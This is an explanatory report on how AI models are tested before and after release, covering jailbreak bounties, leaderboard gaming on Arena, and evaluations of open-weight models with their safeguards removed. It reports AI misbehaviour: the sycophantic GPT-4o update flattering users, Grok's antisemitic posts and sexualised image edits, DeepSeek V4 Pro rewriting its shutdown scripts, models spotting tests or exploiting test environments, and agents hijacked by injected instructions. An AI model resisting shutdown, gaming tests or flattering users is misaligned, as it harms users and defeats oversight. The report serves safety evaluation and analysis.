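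Developers now run some of their most sensitive contests in private. Anthropic kept using paid testers through HackerOne, which had helped with both of its earlier tests. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) also thank two government institutes and FAR.AI in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for attacking later versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five questions about biology. OpenAI vetted the participants and made them keep their prompts and findings confidential.

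This secrecy may be justified for biology, but it removes much of what made the earlier events public. If a tester finds a serious fault and OpenAI decides not to fix it, the tester cannot warn anyone.

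## User votes, tester warnings and failed launches

Contest entrants try to make a model fail, but developers also test unreleased models on people who only want to use one, usually without saying who made them. Makers of both open-weight and hosted models do this, so the public may test an open-weight model before anyone can download it.

### Voting on unnamed models

The best-known site for such tests is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names, some of which are codenames for unreleased models.

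Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates players' strength from the results of head-to-head games. Each model gets a score R, and the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. A model can therefore rank far above another whose answers voters still often prefer.

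Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's rules as of April 2026, lets developers test several variants of an unreleased model under codenames. Once a variant has the votes needed for a stable score (at least 1,000), Arena privately tells the developer the result and removes the variant. It also gives the developer users' conversations with the model, after removing personal data. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 limited this sharing to samples of up to 20% of the votes, but a developer that serves the model through its own API receives every prompt.

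OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests on to many different models, offers unnamed "stealth" models free for a limited time. According to Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), OpenAI once gave it an unreleased model for a two-week trial. Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, the hidden provider may receive what users write, and may train on it if the model's listing says so. The provider of one such model, Crouton Alpha, listed on 3 November 2026, may keep the conversations but not train on them.

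The same agreement forbids users from bypassing a model's safety measures or publishing confidential technical information about its performance. Red-teaming a stealth model would break the first rule, and warning others might break the second. Developers can use these previews to learn whether a model is useful for real work, but the previews are poorly suited to finding jailbreaks.

### Why a preference vote is not a safety test

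A vote records which of two answers the user preferred. If both are dangerous, one still wins, and a model that refuses a dangerous request often loses to one that answers it. Voters may also miss faults that take expertise to recognise.

Rare faults barely affect the score. A fault that appears once in 10,000 answers has a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 votes. If it appears once, the model loses at most one vote.

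The conversations are more useful for safety than the votes because developers could search them for harmful answers. Neither Arena's nor OpenRouter's rules require this, and developers rarely say whether they do it.

### Many private variants, one public score

The system also gives developers a way to improve their ranking without improving their models much. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million votes and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its open-weight Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had tested ten. Meta did a great deal of public testing before it published any weights, but it learned only which variant people liked.

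Scores vary by chance, so a developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will tend to publish one inflated by luck. To measure this variation, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

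Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer with many attempts can exploit noise. Each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about two standard errors, or 22 points, above their true level.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing 10 or 20 variants raised the best score by 50 to 100 points. Arena objected that this result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the effect shrinks to zero as new votes come in after release.

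New votes remove the luck from choosing among 27 variants, but the developer still ends up with the one that best suits the voters' taste. Arena sees no problem with this. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models match the preferences of millions of people. Arena also said that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison found that reply disappointing because he thought it didn't address the paper's point.

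Singh and colleagues also complained that hosted models received most of the data. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together. Arena countered that open models made up 40.9%, and said the paper had put their share at 8.8%. The two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The 8.8% covers only models whose developers also share their code and data, and adding the open-weight models brings it to almost 39%.

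Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers who wrote the paper work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to the companies it ranks.

Arena has since changed several rules. It now lists the models it retires, and if it first tested a model anonymously, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It has not adopted the paper's first recommendation, to publish the scores of all variants, including those the developer withdraws, so readers still can't tell whether a score is a developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

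### The Llama 4 that people voted for

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it credited the mid-sized model, Maverick, with a score of 1,417 on the site, but said the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta published the weights for a different version, which ranked 32nd once voters had tried it.

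The site released more than 2,000 of the paired comparisons so people could judge for themselves. The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons. When the site adjusted the scores for style, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, so the style differences the site measures explain only part of that version's advantage.

Willison (2025) quotes the site's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. But Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later conceded that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

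Because the weights were open, the site could add the published version and compare the two, which made the mismatch easy to establish. With a hosted model, outsiders depend much more on what the developer tells them. Arena now requires a developer that wants a public score before launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and removes the model if the two differ.

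Thousands of people had examined a Llama 4 model before release, but the model offered for download was a different one, so their judgements were of little use to anyone who downloaded it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o was sycophantic, a fault that users liked, at least at first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update passed review. As well as flattering users, the model agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

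| Check before launch | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests that can block a launch | The update went ahead to a user trial | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave the numbers more weight |
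| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked the model | People enjoy being agreed with |

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then judged the updated model in a trial that measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how people used the model. Like the new training signal, these measures largely reflected users' approval, so a model that had learned to earn approval would do well in the trial even if it was sycophantic.

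Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. The winning version, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to return each day, which had become an important measure for the company.

OpenAI then launched the update, which had scored well, despite its testers' misgivings, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Complaints began at once, and one user got the model to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

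The public tested the model in both the trial and the launch, with opposite results. Part of the difference is that the launch reached more people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The trial also recorded only ratings and visits, whereas after the launch people could describe what bothered them and post examples. Asking some trial users to explain their ratings might have revealed the fault earlier.

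### What the testers knew

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy.

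Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees' version is right, OpenAI overruled a correct diagnosis rather than the vague unease it described, and the missing test for sycophancy was less of an excuse. OpenAI also had an example to follow, since Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, by a former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, agrees that the company should have had such a test but raises the question of what it would have shown. A poor score would have helped only if somebody had decided in advance what score was unacceptable.

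Withdrawing the update did not remove the sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Sam Altman said the "last couple of" updates had both been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that one of these was the March version OpenAI had just restored. The company kept it because an older one would have been worse at maths, science and coding. In March, a month before the failed update, users had already begun sending Altman puzzling emails about their conversations.

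The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The cases do not show how many of these crises the model caused, or how many involved the withdrawn update. But they are a reason to treat excessive agreement as a safety problem as well as an annoyance.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

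OpenAI promised several changes in May 2025. Outsiders can check some of them.

| Promise | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Kept for GPT-5, with published results |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch, even without firm numbers | Partly supported: OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over its behaviour, but on the basis of tests |
| Announce small updates and explain known limitations | Largely kept in the examples below |
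| Give hands-on testing more weight in decisions | Outsiders can't observe this |
| Sometimes run an "alpha" trial for volunteers before launch | No clear public evidence |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the main evidence on the first promise. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and its replacement scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score in training, so if it graded the fixed test in a similar way, some of the improvement on that test could reflect training to satisfy the grader. The result from real conversations is more persuasive, though OpenAI measured it itself and called it preliminary.

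Later that year OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how the model responds to people in distress. It reported that answers falling short of its standard became 65% to 80% less common.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced even a small change in May 2026, which made GPT-5.5 Instant easier to read and less likely to use bullet points. Tech Edition's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT 5.3 Instant with fewer refusals and improved answers* reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it acknowledged that the model's tone still needed work in languages other than English.

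OpenAI's most important promise, that testers' doubts alone can stop a launch, is the hardest to verify. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that OpenAI will stop a launch over a model's behaviour when its tests go badly. In April 2025, however, the tests went well and only the testers had doubts. Nobody outside the company knows whether such doubts would stop a launch today. The commercial pressure has also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

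### Launches with little or no known review

OpenAI explained its failure in enough detail for outsiders to tell which check went wrong. Other developers have explained much less, so it is important to separate what is known about their checks from what the failure only suggests.

Meta released Galactica, an open-weight model trained on scientific texts, in November 2022, with a website where anyone could try it. Users quickly got it to write authoritative-sounding articles with invented facts and references, and Meta took the website down after three days, though the weights remained available. The model's paper had reported automated tests for bias, toxic language and truthfulness. The website also warned that the model could make things up, so Meta knew of the fault in general and apparently thought a warning would be enough. It is not known whether anyone had asked the model for this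 kind of nonsense before the release.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software and instructions around the model. The change had been live for about 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users, a problem similar to GPT-4o's.

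xAI had promised a check for this kind of change. In May 2025, after Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company said that somebody had altered its instructions without authorisation and had bypassed the review process. It undertook to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. In July, then, either a reviewer approved the new instructions or the promised review failed to operate. xAI's apology explained the technical cause but not which of these happened. A thorough test of the model itself might not have helped, because the fault came from text that xAI added afterwards.

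Around the start of 2026, X users found they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok edited pictures of real women and some children into sexualised images and posted them publicly. X first limited the feature to paying users and later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. The European Commission's investigation covers whether X properly assessed the risks before it introduced Grok's features.

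Little is publicly known about what xAI tested before it launched the image feature. Users needed only a short, obvious request to abuse it, so a reviewer who tried one would probably have seen the problem within minutes. xAI had also offered a "spicy" mode for sexual content since August 2025, so someone there had very likely thought about the subject. It seems likely that xAI either did not test this use or accepted the risk, but the evidence doesn't show which.

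Hosting this model did not prevent the harm that Kapoor and colleagues had identified as a particular risk of open image generators, but it let X restrict the feature afterwards.

### Not looking, missing and overruling

A fault can get through review because nobody checks for it, because reviewers miss it, or because the company launches despite their warnings. All three happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its user trial measured the wrong things, and it launched the model even though some testers had noticed something wrong.

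Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. If nobody looked for the fault, the developer needs a new test, and after a public failure it usually knows which one. If people looked and missed the fault, as Anthropic's red-teamers did with Claude Fable 5, the developer needs better measures or more varied testers. More testers would not have changed the last stage of the GPT-4o decision, because OpenAI already had people who sensed the fault but lacked the authority to stop the launch.

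Releasing a model despite a bad finding can be reasonable. The Apertus team released its models despite poor health advice in Serbian, and explained that other open-weight models were worse. OpenAI released GPT-5's main model although it did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. Researchers read the sexual exploitation answers and judged them low in severity. Both developers published their findings and reasons, so readers could disagree. With GPT-4o, the public heard about the testers' doubts only after the launch had failed.

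These cases are a biased sample of reviews. Outsiders hear about faults that are shocking or funny, and about models with many users. Grok's posts were public from the start, while harm in a private conversation may surface only through a lawsuit or a journalist. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is over 10,000 times the number of crises the reporters found. Most of those signs may have nothing to do with the model, but the comparison gives some idea of how many cases a count of known ones could miss. Outsiders also usually don't hear about faults that reviewers catch before launch.

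The bias also makes testers' warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose testers have doubts about 20 of every 100 updates, the company launches all 100, and two of the 20 fail badly. The public hears about the two correct warnings, while the company remembers the 18 that came to nothing. Warnings that are wrong nine times out of ten may still be worth acting on. If a week of further testing costs 1 unit and a public failure costs 50, delaying all 20 updates by a week would cost 20 and could save up to 100.

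## Experiments on open-weight models with their safeguards removed

OpenAI's testers judged the failed GPT-4o update by the answers ordinary users would receive. With an open-weight model, the most dangerous answers may come from a copy altered to remove its guardrails and refusals, and a reviewer can learn little about what that copy would write from reading the original model's refusals.

Refusals can make a model's test scores misleading. Gryphon Free Response is a biology test with detailed questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 0% as released because it refused to answer. A private version, which OpenAI had trained to comply and to do well at biology, scored higher than the experts.

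Refusal scores also don't reliably show which open-weight model is safer. In Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), six open-weight models all score between 98.5% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, a widely used set of harmful requests. On FORTRESS, a harder test, the same models score from 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 78% for Inkling.

A developer can learn more by removing the safeguards from a copy of its own model, keeping that version private and measuring what it can do. The Apertus team gave such versions to its outside reviewers, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines have described similar tests.

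### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who knows how to train models, can collect data on dangerous subjects and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, took the attacker's role and used the company's own training software.

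The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology, using expert material and a web browser, and separately at hacking.

The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, then one of OpenAI's best hosted models. The biology tests used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get from o3 with jailbreaks.

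| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Solving problems with protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
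| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |

Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges raised its score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to carry out a long series of steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

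Wallace and colleagues estimated, however, that with 367 tries at each professional challenge, the model would solve 75% of them at least once. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so a developer that can't spend millions could still learn a good deal from a cheaper version of this test.

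OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the results informed the release. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach this level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well.

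The first question is how dangerous the model itself is, while the second depends on what others have released. OpenAI needed to answer both because a model could be well below High and still be far more useful to an attacker than anything else available for download, or it could match its rivals when all of them were dangerous. High was also a realistic possibility, since OpenAI had begun treating a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only weeks earlier.

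The test falls slightly short of a true "worst case", so its result is best read as a minimum for what a skilled attacker could achieve. The researchers acknowledge that they had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and that further training on biology texts might have revealed more ability. Attackers also have years after a release to improve their methods.

The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but did not give those models the same harmful training. They therefore probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

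### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. The company had tested the model's dangerous knowledge and its ability to use that knowledge in realistic settings, and checked for more ordinary misuse. It said the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

The company gives a combined summary of the findings from its four outside testers (Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research). The testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models and, "where relevant", no meaningfully weaker safeguards. The second finding is useful to a business that runs Inkling as published, but not relevant to an attacker who removes the safeguards.

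Outsiders can't easily check this summary. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a web page listing the organisation's assessments of models, has no entry for Inkling, though it has entries for more than a dozen OpenAI models. In one case, Apollo Research qualified its own reassuring result.

Thinking Machines also trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. It concluded that these versions offered no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. But it published no scores for them, so readers can't check how close they were. The company doesn't describe training the models to become better at biology or hacking. If it did no such training, the test was narrower than OpenAI's.

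The published scores are for the models with their refusals in place. According to the model card, Inkling still sometimes answers harmful requests that users frame indirectly or as role-play. The card recommends adding a guardrail such as Llama Guard, which is sensible advice for a company building a chatbot.

Ability is only part of the comparison, because a model that more people can run is available to more attackers. Inkling's compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory, or four Nvidia B300 chips. Inkling-Small came out 15 days later, and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) states that its compressed version needs 180 gigabytes, or one B300. The smaller model still scored higher on a standard programming test, with 80.2% to Inkling's 77.6%. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use, but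 does not explain how it measured this.

### A baseline that rises

Both companies relied on marginal risk, as did Meta when it released Code World Model, a smaller programming model. The models they chose for comparison show how the baseline changes.

| New model | Open-weight models used for comparison | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | May add a little to biological risk, but no significant advance |
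| Code World Model (assessment dated May 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss | No additional severe risk |
| Inkling (July 2026) | "Existing open-weight models" | No material addition to risk |

OpenAI had to justify gpt-oss by comparing it with rival models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses gpt-oss as one of its comparison models, so any risk gpt-oss added is now part of Meta's baseline.

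If every developer released only models no more dangerous than existing ones, the baseline would never rise. It rises because some developers don't follow this rule and others allow small increases. If one developer publishes a much more dangerous model, it raises the limit for careful developers, who can then release equally dangerous models and truthfully report no increase over the baseline.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. If open-weight models stay that close, the rule will permit developers to release models about as capable as the best hosted models were eight months earlier, however dangerous those capabilities are.

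Small increases are also hard to detect. Meta gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. Code World Model solved 10 of them and gpt-oss solved 11. On a simple comparison of totals, a new model would have to solve 19 for its lead over a model that solved 10 to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Comparing the models challenge by challenge would be more sensitive, but each of several successive real improvements could still be too small to reach significance.

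Wallace and colleagues themselves warned about this gradual build-up and wrote that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends first setting a stable limit on tolerable risk, then measuring additions against it. OpenAI took this approach in its first question about gpt-oss. Thinking Machines says that failing to advance the frontier is "important but not sufficient", but its conclusion about Inkling is still a comparison with other open-weight models.

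Tse and colleagues argue that warning levels should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because guardrails and access controls can reduce the risk from a hosted model. By that argument, even the threshold in OpenAI's first question was too lenient, since the company applied the same High level to gpt-oss as to its hosted models.

Meta did not test a version with the safeguards removed. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and left harmful fine-tuning for future assessments. This assumption is weak because a non-expert can download a copy that an expert has altered. Meta also noticed that models sometimes gave general advice about a hacking challenge instead of attempting it, perhaps because of their safety training. Some scores may therefore understate what the models can do.

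OpenAI and Meta reached similar conclusions from quite different tests. The attacker in OpenAI's test had a million dollars and expert skills, while the attacker in Meta's had neither. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Readers would then know which attacker a developer had ruled out, though this wouldn't settle which attacker is the right one to test.

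### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

An evaluator can also switch off a model's guardrails without changing its weights. Concordia AI did this in its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, published in November 2026. It tested the model through an API, so its results without guardrails show what people get if they download the model and run it unchanged. A copy trained not to refuse could behave worse.

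The assessment covered hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424, and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and the hosted GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight models.

The model was behind the leading models but could still do harm. It could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, though it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than the human baselines on some biology tests, and it might help people solve problems in laboratory work.

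When testers used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If the two sets of figures are directly comparable, guardrails recovered less than half of the loss in at least one area.

In the shutdown test, the model rewrote its shutdown scripts 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% with them, which is still high for a behaviour developers want to eliminate.

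Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting both figures because the model often recognised that it was being tested, particularly in the tests of shutdown and misalignment. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the situation as a game and resist more readily. Concordia AI also found that the model sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

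Apollo Research had the same difficulty with a hosted model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 41% to 51% of its samples contained references to being tested. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Concordia AI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 is substantially safer than its predecessor. It is more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less likely than the other models, and its attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models.

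These improvements benefit people who use DeepSeek's service, but they are less certain for downloaded copies. A user can undo the model's greater reluctance to persuade people, but its weaker ability to manipulate people covertly is harder to reverse, since an attacker would have to train the model to do it better.

Concordia AI has been paid by DeepSeek and has also worked with Z.ai, whose model GLM-5.3 is part of the comparison. There is no sign that these ties affected the results, but it would be useful for an evaluator independent of both companies to repeat the experiments.

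### Training a model to resist modification

Developers can test a model with its safeguards removed to learn how dangerous that version is. They can also try to make the safeguards harder to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, but they tested these methods against different attacks and scored them differently, so it was hard to tell which worked.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models. Some modifications were deliberate attacks, while others imitated a business fine-tuning a model on harmless data. For each combination of model and modification, the researchers tried 40 settings to find the most damaging one.

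The researchers used StrongREJECT, the same benchmark on which unmodified models appear very safe, but scored harmfulness instead of refusal. An answer gets 0 if it is safe and up to 1 if it complies in a specific and convincing way. They counted only modified versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

That condition excludes attacks that severely reduce the model's capabilities. Without it, one version of Qwen3-8B scored high for harmfulness, but its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model would comply with a criminal's requests but might not give much useful help.

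Under the most damaging modification, all 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness, and those with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more likely to give harmful answers, though the effect was smaller. A business that customises an open-weight model can therefore weaken its safeguards by accident, so it needs to test its own version.

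The defences mostly failed too. On one Llama model, the TAR method limited worst-case harmfulness the most, reducing it from 0.88 to 0.76. But the defended model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended version. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Two other methods left Llama models scoring 7% to 9%, about the same as guessing, and attackers could still make them produce harmful answers.

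Defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a method called Booster, which then reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Under a full-strength attack, every defended version in this experiment had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Such defences might prevent some accidental damage but would not stop a determined attacker.

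Researchers often measure how long a defence lasts by counting training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps or more, but that the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence. Even thousands of steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable data could be a greater obstacle, but nobody knows how much it would slow an attacker.

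Most of the models in TamperBench were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran a few attacks on two larger ones and found no sign that size protects a model. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81. But Inkling is almost 14 times as large as Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Altering a model that large takes far more equipment and skill, so fewer people could do it.

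A harmfulness score also doesn't show whether an answer would work. A small model may confidently give wrong instructions for making a weapon. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on hacking and on biological and chemical knowledge, and found that the gap widened with model size.

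Removing refusals exposes more in a large model than in a small one because the large model contains more knowledge that the refusals were blocking. So a developer can't test the smallest member of a model family and assume that the largest is equally safe. Both model families are now old, and the size of the gap may be quite different in current models, but there is no obvious reason for the trend to have reversed.

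### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If attackers can remove a model's refusals, its developer could try to keep the model from learning dangerous information in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach by filtering texts about biological threats out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering greatly reduced what the model knew about the subject, and that the model resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Defences added after training have usually failed much sooner.

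The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents. Stephen Casper helped write *Deep Ignorance*, TamperBench and the review that discusses both, so the three sources are not independent.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous biological texts and roughly halved the data it used from several biology datasets. To test whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two models then did about equally well on biology tests.

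The two results don't necessarily conflict. Half the data may be enough for a model to learn most of a subject, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove the dangerous part altogether. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a lot, but developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, which makes comparison difficult.

Filtering seems best suited to subjects that depend on specific facts. Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of protocols, conditions and results that a model learns from particular documents. The company acknowledges that a more capable model might still work out some of the missing facts by reasoning. Hacking is harder to filter because people use many of the same skills to attack and defend software. Removing the relevant texts could also make the model worse at ordinary programming.

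A model that lacks knowledge can also look it up. The filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. Access to a browser was one of the two main reasons gpt-oss improved at biology in OpenAI's test. Human experts search their own subjects better than novices do, so a model trained without a subject might be worse at finding and using the right sources. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

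## What happens after weights are published

Once a model's weights are public, outsiders find many faults in it. There is much less evidence about whether they report those faults, whether the developer fixes them in a later version, and whether users switch to that version.

### What outsiders find

CAISI, the US government's evaluation centre, regularly publishes tests of open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models answered 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

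CAISI has since evaluated several other models, and it usually publishes its results about a month after a model comes out.

| Model | Launch | CAISI's results | Days between | Main safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 | Easy to jailbreak and hijack |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | No jailbreak results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About 7 | No jailbreak results |
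| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Never refused to develop a working attack |
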